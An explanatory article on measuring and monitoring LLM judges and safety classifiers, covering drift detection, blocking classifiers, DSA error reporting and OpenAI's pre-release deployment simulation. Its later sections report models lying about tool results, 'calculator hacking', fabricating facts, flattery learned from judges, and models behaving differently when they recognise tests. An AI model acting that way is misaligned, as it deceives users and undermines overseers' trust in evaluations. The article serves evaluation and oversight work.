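new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet × (baseline − gap))

This version gains when the judge becomes harsher, and a second bet, with baseline and gap swapped, gains when it becomes more lenient. The program sets the size of each bet using only earlier results and keeps it small enough that the wealth can never fall below zero.

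Suppose the shop's judge also rates how helpful each reply is, and its scores have always averaged 0.04 above the human labels. The baseline is then (0.04 + 1) / 2, or 0.52. After an update, the judge gives 0.50 to an anchor with a human label of 0.75, so the gap is (0.50 − 0.75 + 1) / 2, or 0.375. A bet of 0.8 multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.8 × (0.52 − 0.375), or 1.116, so a wealth of 10 becomes 11.16. The opposite bet of the same size loses 11.6% of its wealth.

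If the judge has not changed, the gap equals the baseline on average, and every bet is fair. A gambler who starts with 1 coin, plays only fair games and never borrows has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching 100 coins, however long they play. Statisticians call this Ville's inequality. It lets the team check the wealth after every score without raising the risk of a false alarm above the stated limit, which makes the method "anytime-valid".

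Li's judge scored five qualities, with two bets on each, and the alarm went off when the wealth of any of the ten bets reached 100. The total risk of a false alarm was therefore at most 10%. In general, the threshold is twice the number of qualities divided by the accepted risk. If every re-scored anchor had the same gap as in the example, a bet's wealth would rise from 1 to 100 after 42 re-scores, or 210 live outputs. Real gaps vary, so detection usually takes longer.

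Li compared the betting method with the common practice of running a z-test (a standard test for a change in an average) on recent scores after each new score arrives. Each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows over hundreds of tests. In simulated streams of 1,200 outputs in which nothing changed, the repeated z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another, compared with 3% on both for the betting method. An older method for detecting changes, tuned on separate streams to limit false alarms, raised them in 8% and 3% of streams, but it detected one subtle change in the judge only 8% and 40% of the time.

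### Attributing an alarm to the judge or the product

In Li's system, a second set of bets tracks the judge's scores on a sample of live outputs and raises an alarm when quality appears to drop on some topic. A judge that has become harsher can also set off this alarm, so the system waits for a fixed number of outputs, called the guard window, before attributing the alarm to the product. If the anchor alarm has gone off by the end of the window, the system attributes the alarm to the judge instead.

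Li tested the rule on ratings of assistant replies and of summaries. Li either replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash or kept the same model and gave it a stricter prompt. The table shows how many runs ended with the system attributing the problem to the judge.

| Change in the judge | Anchors | Guard window | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 200, one re-score per 5 outputs | 300 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
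| New model | 50, one re-score per 20 outputs | 300 | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one re-score per 5 outputs | 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one re-score per 5 outputs | 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

All 60 runs with the new model tested the same model change, using outputs from the same set of about 1,500. They show that the method detects this change reliably, but provide little evidence about other updates. The new model was also slightly more lenient, so it was unlikely to set off an alarm about falling quality. The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution because it made a healthy product look worse.

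In half of the runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also got worse. Li's rule deliberately attributes these cases to the judge, because a changed judge can no longer provide trustworthy evidence about the product. Such runs made up 53 of the 110 correct attributions for assistant replies. A team that finds its judge has changed should therefore recalibrate it and then check the product again.

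With too few anchors, the system can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. In another test, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25. With 50 anchors and one re-score per 20 outputs, the system wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 98 of 120 runs on assistant replies, because the quality alarm went off long before the anchor alarm. With 200 anchors and one re-score per 5 outputs, it never made this mistake. The full system cost about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score every output. When only the product got worse, it still missed the decline in 17 of 60 runs.

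Li's bets also track only the average gap, so they can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose the shop has 100 defective and 100 sound anchors, and an update makes its judge miss 10 more of the defective ones and flag 10 more of the sound ones. The average gap stays the same, but the flag rate in live traffic would rise from 3.6% to 13.4%. The shop should therefore run separate bets for defective and sound anchors, which track sensitivity and specificity. Li also notes that the anchors are pooled across topics, so a change in the judge on only one topic may go undetected, and that the human labels become outdated when the standard changes.

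An alarm about the product doesn't show how much worse it is. Giving both versions the same requests tests this directly. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, apply betting to this comparison. A request counts as +1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to label a request when both versions give the same final answer. For the rest, a judge predicts the result and people label one request at a time, until the evidence shows that accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within the team's chosen tolerance.

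People also have to label some requests on which the judge is confident. If the method rarely selected these, one unexpected label could wipe out the accumulated evidence, so the method could place only small bets. Zhou and colleagues found that selecting requests mainly by the judge's uncertainty required more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their own method, which also considers how wrong each prediction could be, required fewer labels than every alternative they tried. Their method suits single answers better than long conversations, because a customer would have replied differently to a different answer.

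### An unchanged judge on new kinds of traffic

A judge can also become less reliable without changing, because it agrees less with people on the different cases it now faces. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses "judge drift" in this second sense. Anchors cannot reveal this kind of drift, since they do not change either.

Suppose the shop starts selling in a new country, which soon accounts for 20% of conversations. The assistant lacks information about the local returns law, and 5% of these conversations are defective. The judge lacks the same information and catches only 20% of the defects. The shop's overall defect rate rises from 1% to 1.8%, but the flag rate rises only from 3.57% to 3.63%, and the anchor scores do not change.

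Only fresh labels from the new traffic would reveal the problem. In 300 random conversations from the new country, reviewers would find about 15 defects, and the judge would have caught about 3 of them. If the judge still had a sensitivity of 60%, it would catch so few in only about one in 500 such samples. A sample of 300 conversations from all of the shop's traffic would contain only 5 or 6 defects, too few to show much. When a team knows where its traffic is new, it should label more conversations there and weight them when it estimates the overall rate.

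A better product can cause the same problem, because the judge may be less accurate on the new outputs. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three small models to choose the correct answer from a pair. On mathematics problems, all three did worse on answers from newer, stronger models than on answers from the older models they had trained on. They also did worse on questions they had not seen in training. Large general-purpose models with a written rubric may be less affected. Schultzberg points out that scoring more outputs does not remove this kind of error, whether the outputs come from live traffic or a prepared test.

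Once fresh labels show that a judge has become less accurate, the team can revise the judge's prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues tested repeated revision on streams of 500 turns from German and English conversations with shopping chatbots. People had rated the turns from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias and toxicity. A program rewrote the judge's prompt up to six times per stream, using the human ratings up to that point. After the 214th turn, the mix of ratings changed abruptly.

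After the last revision, all 12 combinations of method and judge had a lower typical error than a judge whose prompt had never changed, although most had not regained the advantage they had before the shift. Before that revision, some had done much worse than the judge with the unchanged prompt. The table shows results for one method, which rewrites only the scoring rubric, on one type of stream with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge.

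| Turns | Average error, in rating points | Compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the shift | 0.36 | 55% lower |
| 215–265, after the shift | 1.10 | 78% higher |
| 266–417, after the next revision | 1.33 | 106% higher |
| 418–500, after the last revision | 0.44 | 36% lower |

The revised rubric probably fitted the old traffic too closely, though the experiment does not prove it. The schedule may explain why the next revision made things worse. At turn 265, the program learned from turns 164 to 265, half of which came before the shift, and then chose among candidate rubrics by testing them on an earlier batch that came entirely before the shift. A team that revises its judge after a change should hold back some of its newest labels for choosing among candidate rubrics.

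Using more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for revision did not reliably help. With Gemma 4 as the judge, one method used 18.7 million tokens and reached an average error of 0.50, while a larger version of the same method used 26.3 million and did no better. The timing of revisions also mattered. With the rubric method, revising whenever the error on the last 20 turns passed a limit gave a typical error of 0.47 over the whole stream, compared with 0.53 on a fixed schedule, but required more revisions.

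These figures leave out human review, which would probably be the largest cost. The experiment assumed that a correct human rating arrived immediately after every turn, but the shop would have to pay reviewers and wait for their ratings. Each revision also creates a new judge, so the developers have to re-estimate its error rates, reset the anchor baseline, and run the old and new prompts on the same conversations to keep the dashboard's history comparable.

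### Netflix's recommendation explanations

Kong and colleagues describe how Netflix tried to monitor its judges for both senses of drift. Netflix uses a language model to write short explanations of why it recommends a title, such as a line comparing a holiday romance with one the member has already watched. The system produced hundreds of thousands of distinct explanations a week. Three judges, one for each requirement an explanation must meet, decided which explanations members could see.

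The team started with about 900 human-labelled explanations, about 54% of them failures. Failures are much rarer in ordinary output, but the team needed enough of them to measure how often the judges caught one. The examples came from experts, a language model that wrote borderline cases, and the explanation system itself. Raters gave a reason for every failure.

A second model then revised each judge's rubric, using cases where the judge and the raters disagreed and cases where they rejected an explanation for different reasons. On held-out examples for two of the three requirements, the judges caught a larger share of bad explanations when the revisions used reasons as well as labels than when they used labels alone. The third judge already had little room to improve. The reasons mattered because the system sent them back to the writing model, which could revise a rejected explanation up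 to three times before the system dropped it. More than 75% of explanations eventually passed.

Every week, the team sampled about 300 explanations for people to label. It stratified the sample by whether the judges had passed the explanation without revision, passed it after revision or dropped it, and included extra explanations for new titles, where drift was most likely. At least three raters labelled each explanation, and the majority label became the reference. The team also added the new labels to the tuning set so that it reflected changes in the catalogue.

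The team then scored the judge and each rater against the majority label on three measures: the share of bad explanations caught, the share of good ones passed, and how often the judge gave the right reason for a failure. An alert went off if:

judge's score < raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

The team applied the rule to the whole sample and to new titles separately. An alert would start another round of rubric revision, but a person had to approve the new rubric before it went live. The team kept the old rubric so it could switch back if needed.

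Netflix tested the system in a five-week experiment with tens of millions of members on its mobile app. Compared with members who saw no explanations, those who did spent 0.2% more of their viewing on titles they had not watched before and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play. Both increases are relative and statistically significant. They support showing explanations, but the experiment did not measure how much the judges or the weekly checks contributed, because the judges had screened every explanation that members saw.

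No alert went off during the five weeks, so the response to drift never ran in production. In their weekly reading, raters still noticed explanations that met every requirement but were confusing, and comparisons between stand-up specials that shared descriptive tags but came from very different cultures. When such a pattern recurred, experts changed the guideline, and the team revised the judges to match.

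Updating the labelling guidelines for raters and judges together keeps them consistent, but their agreement could stay high while the meaning of a "good" explanation shifts. A trend in the pass rate would then reflect both better explanations and the new definition. Relabelling a few hundred old explanations under each new guideline would separate the two effects.

### Testing Netflix's alert rule

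Kong and colleagues based the threshold on the raters' scores so that a difficult week would not count against the judge. That aim is reasonable, but a standard deviation calculated from three raters is very noisy. If the raters' scores were normally distributed with a true standard deviation of 3 points, the calculated value would fall between about 0.5 and 5.8 points in 95% of weeks, so the threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 11.5 points below the raters' average. A judge exactly as good as a typical rater would set off an alert in about 11% of checks.

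The raters also have an advantage over the judge, because each of them helps to set the majority label. Suppose that three raters and the judge each catch 80% of bad explanations, independently of one another, and never reject a good one. Each rater will have rejected 86% of the explanations that the majority rejects, and the judge only 80%, so the judge scores 6 points lower even though it is equally good.

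Three measures on two samples make at least six checks a week. At 11% per check, a judge as good as a typical rater would have set off about three alerts in five weeks, and the raters' advantage would have led to more. There may have been no alerts because the judges were better than a typical rater, or because differences between the raters kept the threshold low. Kong and colleagues do not publish the weekly scores, so outsiders cannot tell.

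One careless rater can lower the threshold a lot. If three raters catch 92%, 90% and 88% of bad explanations, the threshold is 86%. If the third rater catches only 70%, the average drops to 84%, the standard deviation rises from 2 to 12 points, and the threshold falls to 60%. The judge could then miss more than a third of bad explanations without setting off an alert.

A week of difficult explanations may not loosen the threshold, because the standard deviation measures how much the raters' overall scores differ rather than how often they disagree. If each of the three raters misses a different 10% of the explanations that the majority rejects, all three score 90% and the standard deviation is zero. The judge then has to reach 90%, however hard the explanations were.

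A few changes would make the rule more reliable. Netflix could compare each person only with labels from the other people, as Yang and colleagues do, which removes the raters' advantage. By that measure, the best judge in their study was well below human level on one dataset (a kappa of 0.75 against 0.92) and slightly above it on another (0.62 against 0.56). Netflix could also combine several weeks when it estimates how much raters differ, and set a minimum score that applies however much they differ. To detect a slow decline, it could run a betting test on the weekly difference between the judge and the raters, which would accumulate evidence too weak to set off an alert in any single week.

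## Evaluators that block or reshape the outputs they judge

Unlike a judge that only feeds a dashboard, a classifier that blocks replies changes the conversation, and so removes some of the evidence about whether the block was right. Suppose the online shop places a classifier between its support assistant and its customers. When the classifier stops a reply, the customer gets a short apology and a link to a contact form instead. The shop may find out about a bad reply that got through, because the customer complains or the payment records show that a promised refund never went out. But if the classifier stops a good reply, nobody finds out what it would have led to.

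When an evaluator blocks a reply, the outcome of that reply never happens, which creates the selective-labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the example of a lender, who learns whether an applicant repays only after granting the loan. Verification bias is a related but milder problem, because a team can still get the missing label by paying a reviewer.

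Weighting the released replies does not make up for the missing outcomes of blocked ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact estimates only under two assumptions: selection is unrelated to the outcome among items with the same recorded features, and items of every kind have some chance of selection. Human decision-makers often break the first assumption by acting on unrecorded information. A classifier with a fixed cut-off breaks the second because it releases nothing above the cut-off. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, also argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when every relevant fact is recorded.

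### A classifier that seems to improve

Suppose the assistant writes 100,000 replies a month, 1% of them defective, and the developers eventually hear about every defective reply that reaches a customer. Each month they lower the classifier's cut-off to catch more of the kinds of defect it missed.

| Month | Sensitivity | Specificity | Defects that reached customers | Released replies that were sound | Sound replies blocked | Correct verdicts |
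|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60% | 97% | 400 | 99.59% | 2,970 | 96.6% |
| February | 65% | 93% | 350 | 99.62% | 6,930 | 92.7% |
| March | 70% | 87% | 300 | 99.65% | 12,870 | 86.8% |
| April | 75% | 75% | 250 | 99.66% | 24,750 | 75.0% |

The developers can measure only the number of defects that reached customers and the share of released replies that were sound. Both measures improve every month, but by April the classifier is blocking one in four sound replies, and a quarter of its verdicts are wrong. Because the developers see its misses but not its wrongful blocks, they have reason to make it stricter and none to loosen it. Both measures would be perfect if the classifier released only one reply a month and that reply was sound.

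They can also count the blocks, which rise from 3,570 to 25,500, but such a rise can have several causes. Davy describes a real case in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more of it, Meta might have become better at finding it, or Meta might have removed more innocent posts. Successful appeals also more than doubled, so at least some of the additional actions were probably wrongful.

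### Checking what the classifier blocked

Before the classifier starts blocking replies, the shop can run it silently for a few weeks. It records a verdict on every reply, but all the replies go out, so the developers can compare verdicts with outcomes on both sides of the cut-off. However, customers would receive defective replies that the classifier would have stopped, about 300 in two weeks based on January's figures.

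Running a new classifier silently is less informative when it is meant to replace one that is still blocking replies. Developers can observe outcomes only for replies that the old classifier releases. They can see which of those the new one would have blocked by mistake, but not what would have happened if the replies that only the new one would release had gone out.

Once a classifier is live, people can review a random sample of what it blocks. Reading 300 of January's blocked replies takes about 25 hours and shows that 17% of the blocks were right, give or take 4 points. In April the same review would find that about 3% were right, which should be enough to stop the developers from lowering the cut-off again. As in any audit, reviewers should also read some released replies. Reading disturbing material also distresses reviewers, and reading private material intrudes on users.

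Reviewers can judge the text of a blocked reply but not its consequences. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases where experts consistently make the same decision. This seems reasonable when a reply contradicts the shop's written refund policy, but it is riskier when all the experts could be making the same mistake.

Appeals need fewer reviews because the people affected pick the cases. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and other intermediaries, users can challenge decisions to remove or restrict their posts. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. The share of all decisions that were wrong may be different because, as Davy points out, some people whose posts are wrongly blocked never appeal, and willingness to appeal varies between groups.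 Appeals are an even weaker check on blocked chatbot replies. Unlike someone whose post was removed, the user doesn't know what the blocked reply said and so cannot argue that it was fine.

The shop has to release some blocked replies to learn what happens when replies above the cut-off reach customers. If it released a random 5% of January's blocks, about 180 replies would reach customers, and each would represent 20 blocked replies in the estimates. About 30 of the 180 would be defective. If each one wrongly promised a €40 refund and the shop paid it, the experiment would cost €1,200 a month.

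Random release is unacceptable when the blocked answer might help someone build a weapon or encourage a suicidal user. The shop can compensate a customer for a broken promise, but nobody can reverse a death, and the victims may never have used the product. Releasing even 0.1% of a million blocked answers would send out a thousand. The developers would learn little from these releases, because the harm would rarely appear in their logs. Trained reviewers can usually recognise a dangerous answer from its text, without releasing it.

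### Safety classifiers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies that run safety classifiers mostly rely on labelling both allowed and blocked text, but harmful text is rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) found that 0.04% of sampled prompts to OpenAI's models involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At that rate, a reviewer reading 10,000 random prompts would find about two hateful threats.

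OpenAI therefore chose production data for labelling in repeated rounds:

1. The team drew a large random sample, masked personal information and scored it with the latest moderation model.
2. It selected some items at random, some from those with high scores, and some from those with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain.
3. It adjusted the mix to make it more varied, had people label the items and added them to the training data.

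This selection method captured up to 22 times as many undesired items as random selection. But only random selection could pick up text that the model had wrongly classified as harmless with high confidence.

In one quality check of its annotators, the team took ten items per category that they had labelled undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%, then compared the annotators' labels with an auditor's. This is more informative for rare harms than plain agreement, but the check left out text that neither the annotator nor the model had flagged, so it could not find harmful text that both had missed. Pinterest's more recent system uses weighted sampling, so it can also measure how common violations are.

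*Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to group conversations with its Claude models by topic. To check its safety classifiers, Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each conversation in a random sample a "concern score" from 1 to 5. It then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, and the groups where the two measures diverged included both harmful conversations that the classifiers had missed and harmless ones that they had flagged.

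The classifiers often flagged innocent requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain many personal details. They also flagged statistics about monsters in the game Dungeons & Dragons and programming questions related to security. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence.

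Anthropic treated the concern scores as correct for this comparison, although another model had assigned them. If that model and the classifiers missed the same kind of harm, a group of conversations with that harm would have looked fine on both measures. Clio also needs many similar conversations to form a group, so it is unsuited to finding a single extreme case. Its developers treat its results as leads for further investigation. OpenAI's 2026 search for unknown misalignments applied a similar approach to the assistant's own behaviour.

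Language models are also taking on more of this work at large platforms. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company was starting to deploy more advanced AI to enforce its rules and was using AI to help measure how much violating content remains. If both systems miss the same posts, those posts will stay online and won't be counted in the statistics.

### Reporting error rates under the Digital Services Act

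The Digital Services Act requires online services, except small ones, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) object in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that "accuracy" is vague. Its literal meaning is unsuitable when violations are rare, and the law does not specify which data or whose labels to use.

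*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) is more specific. Since July 2025, it has required services to report accuracy, precision and recall (also called sensitivity) for each type of moderation system, and the largest services must also break the figures down by language. However, the instructions require all three "for automatically removed content", which makes sense only for precision. Recall also depends on the violating content that is still online, so a platform that looked only at removed posts would report a recall of 100%, however much it had missed.

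TikTok's report for the second half of 2025 shows how hard such figures are to interpret. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content, and its automated systems handled 93.8% of violations without human review. The company said 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". If the other 2.4% were wrongful removals, they numbered about 2.5 million.

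The real number of wrongful removals could be higher, depending on who confirmed the decisions. TikTok's report for the last quarter of 2023 defined accuracy as the share of decisions upheld and error as the share overturned, so a wrongful removal that nobody challenged could count as correct. Social Media Today does not explain whether the newer figure uses the same definition. TikTok (2025) had reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, but only 27.8 million removals. The two reports may well have counted different things, so the later figure is weak evidence that the classifiers got worse.

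Davy criticises Meta for not publishing direct estimates of precision, but Meta has since done so. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that over 90% of removals on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram were correct. These figures are worldwide and include removals that were not automated. The report also says that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This percentage is much lower than the share of removals that were wrong because it divides the same mistakes by hundreds of billions of posts, most of which Meta left alone. Neither measure shows how much violating content Meta missed.

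The Act's strictest rules will soon apply to ChatGPT. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the law firm Slaughter and May gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. One is presumably how rules about removed content apply to an answer that a filter blocks before anyone reads it.

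### Revising an output until the judge passes it

A judge can also send a reply back for another attempt, as Netflix's judges do with recommendation explanations. Suppose the shop's judge catches 80% of defective drafts, and the assistant may write up to four drafts per question. For some questions the assistant lacks a fact it needs, so every draft is wrong. If the judge's mistakes on separate drafts are independent, it catches all four with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. A wrong reply goes out the other 59% of the time, and this rises to 89% if the assistant may write ten drafts.

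The judge still catches 80% of single drafts, but the procedure keeps trying until the judge gets one wrong. In practice, drafts of the same reply resemble one another, so the judge's mistakes are less independent and the effect is smaller. But the assistant also rewrites each draft in response to the judge's complaint, which may remove what the judge detected without fixing the error.

When a judge blocks the replies it flags, its verdicts can't be used to measure the defects left in the released replies, because it has passed all of them and the flag rate is zero. If the judge had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% before it began blocking, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give a defect rate of (0 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or −14%.

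Training a model to satisfy a judge can have a more lasting effect, because the model learns to produce more of whatever passes, including errors the judge overlooks. Ratings may have encouraged flattery in the GPT-4o update in this way. Error rates measured before training describe outputs the model no longer writes. Re-scoring an anchor set will not reveal this change, so developers need fresh labels for the trained model's outputs, from reviewers or outcomes that were not used in the training.

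### When automatic revision makes outputs worse

The calculation above assumed that revising a sound reply does no harm. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a study from the company Hosho, tested what happens when a model acts on a judge's complaints. In the main test, two small open models answered requests with requirements that a program could check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, either with or without seeing the requests, and the models then revised their answers once. A program scored the results because a second judge might have shared the first one's mistakes and counted them as improvements.

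The table shows the share of requirements met, and the share of correct answers in two smaller tests.

| | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from a judge that lacked key material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Feedback from a judge that had it | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No feedback, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
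| Feedback with no false complaints | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, acting on the uninformed judge's feedback was much worse than leaving the answers unchanged. The revisions fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that the models had already met. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those, and the other 146 broke as a side effect of other edits. When the models were only told to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. On a subset of 300 answers, the uninformed judge's feedback lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 73% after one round and to 68% after three.

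The judge in that test was given only the answer, which is an extreme case. A more realistic version also gave it the user's request but withheld the requirements, as if they were in separate developer instructions. One round of the judge's feedback still lowered performance by 8 points, while asking for a revision without feedback raised it by 6. The shop would be in a similar position if its judge were given customers' questions but not the returns policy.

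Showing the judge the right material does not always improve the answers. On arithmetic, Gemini could see the problem, but only about 20% of its complaints were correct, and the solutions got slightly worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge and saw the right material, the answers improved on all three tasks.

Kumar and colleagues attribute most of the damage to false complaints. They reached this explanation after an earlier prediction failed, and their follow-up tests compared only three kinds of feedback per task, one of them perfect by design. The arithmetic results also show a second cause. A bare instruction to revise did the most damage there, spoiling 69 of 265 correct solutions, perhaps because the model took the request as a hint that something was wrong. Larger models might be better at ignoring bad feedback.

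The shop can still use precision to judge the risk of revising flagged replies. In January its classifier flagged 600 defective replies and 2,970 sound ones. If the assistant revised all of them and fixed half of the defective replies, it would remove 300 defects. But if it also spoiled one in ten of the sound replies, it would add 297 defects, cancelling nearly all of the gain. The developers can test for this before they automate revisions, because a revision produces a second text to compare with the original, which a block does not. Reviewers can label both versions of a random sample of flagged replies, without knowing which is which and before either is sent to a customer.

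## Forecasting a new model's failure rate and checking it after release

A developer about to release a new model has no production conversations with it to audit, but usually has plenty with the model it will replace. Deployment Simulation, a method that OpenAI published in June 2026, replays those old conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The developers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest, including the old model's reply.
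2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody is tracking yet, and the developers add any they find to their list.
4. The developers fix a judge's prompt for each kind of failure, and the judge labels every new reply. The share it flags is the forecast, which they record.
5. After the release, the same judges label real conversations with the new model, and the developers compare the two rates.

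The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. If the online shop's new assistant asked for an order number where the old one had guessed, the customer's answer would be unknown. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates in early experiments.

Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. When asked to sort transcripts into real traffic and tests, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts as tests in each of six groups of ordinary tests, such as coding tasks and exam questions.

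### How OpenAI tested its forecasts

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, conversations with attachments, and all use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API through which other companies use the models.

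These gaps affect both the forecast and the later measurement, so comparing the two cannot reveal them. For example, if GPT-5.4 often invented passages from uploaded contracts, neither figure would include those cases.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of misalignment, such as lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5 was the judge, and for misalignment it also read the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

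For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made its final forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but not entirely before the release. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team ran the simulations after the fact.

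### Predicting which failures would become more common

The simplest test is whether the simulation correctly predicts if a failure will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing method for disallowed content uses "challenging prompts", which are production prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. If a new model fails on more of them than the old one, the method predicts that failures will become more common.

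Across the three releases, the measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, where a case is one kind of disallowed content in one release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

The gap is less impressive than it looks, because three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism. No model had failed on any of those prompts, so the method predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times. Still, a test set on which every model scores perfectly can't predict a change, and the simulation doesn't need a separate set of prompts for each kind of failure.

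OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast that repeated the old model's rates would probably correlate well too, because some failures are always far more common than others.

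### Comparison with assuming no change

The team had registered a harder test, which was whether the simulation would beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of failures. When failures are rare, the difference between the two scores is approximately:

score difference = actual rate × ln(old rate / forecast) + forecast − old rate

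A positive result means the simulation did worse. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, the result is 35.2 × ln(11.0 / 1.7) + 1.7 − 11.0, or about 56. The table uses unrounded rates, and all figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate | Score difference |
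|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | −1.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Total for all 20 kinds | | | | +64.6 |

The simulation was closer than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the test did not support the claim that the simulation is the better method. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was predicted to nearly disappear but instead tripled, making the forecast 21 times too low.

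The score depends heavily on the most common failures. The simulation forecast the rate of lying about tools very accurately, while assuming no change would have missed a threefold increase. For fabricated facts, assuming no change did better, which cancelled out the simulation's advantage. Without fabricated facts, the total would have been about −35, in the simulation's favour. The researchers at first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With that error, p was 0.20, which also would not have been convincing.

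Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on large changes, which matter most. Among the 11 kinds of failure whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for 8, compared with 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours the simulation, because large changes are the cases where assuming no change was badly wrong. Nobody knows before a release which cases those will be, so a developer who sees a forecast of a large change has to decide whether to believe it. Such a forecast can be wrong even about the direction, as it was for calculator hacking.

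### Simulation errors and changes in traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. After release, the developers can separate these two causes by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's.

| First rate | Second rate | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations | GPT-5.4's real replies | Flaws in the simulated environment |
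| GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations | GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations | Changes in traffic |
| GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations | GPT-5.4's real replies | The whole forecast error |

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for at least a factor of eight (21 / 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect this happened mainly because the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can fix software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

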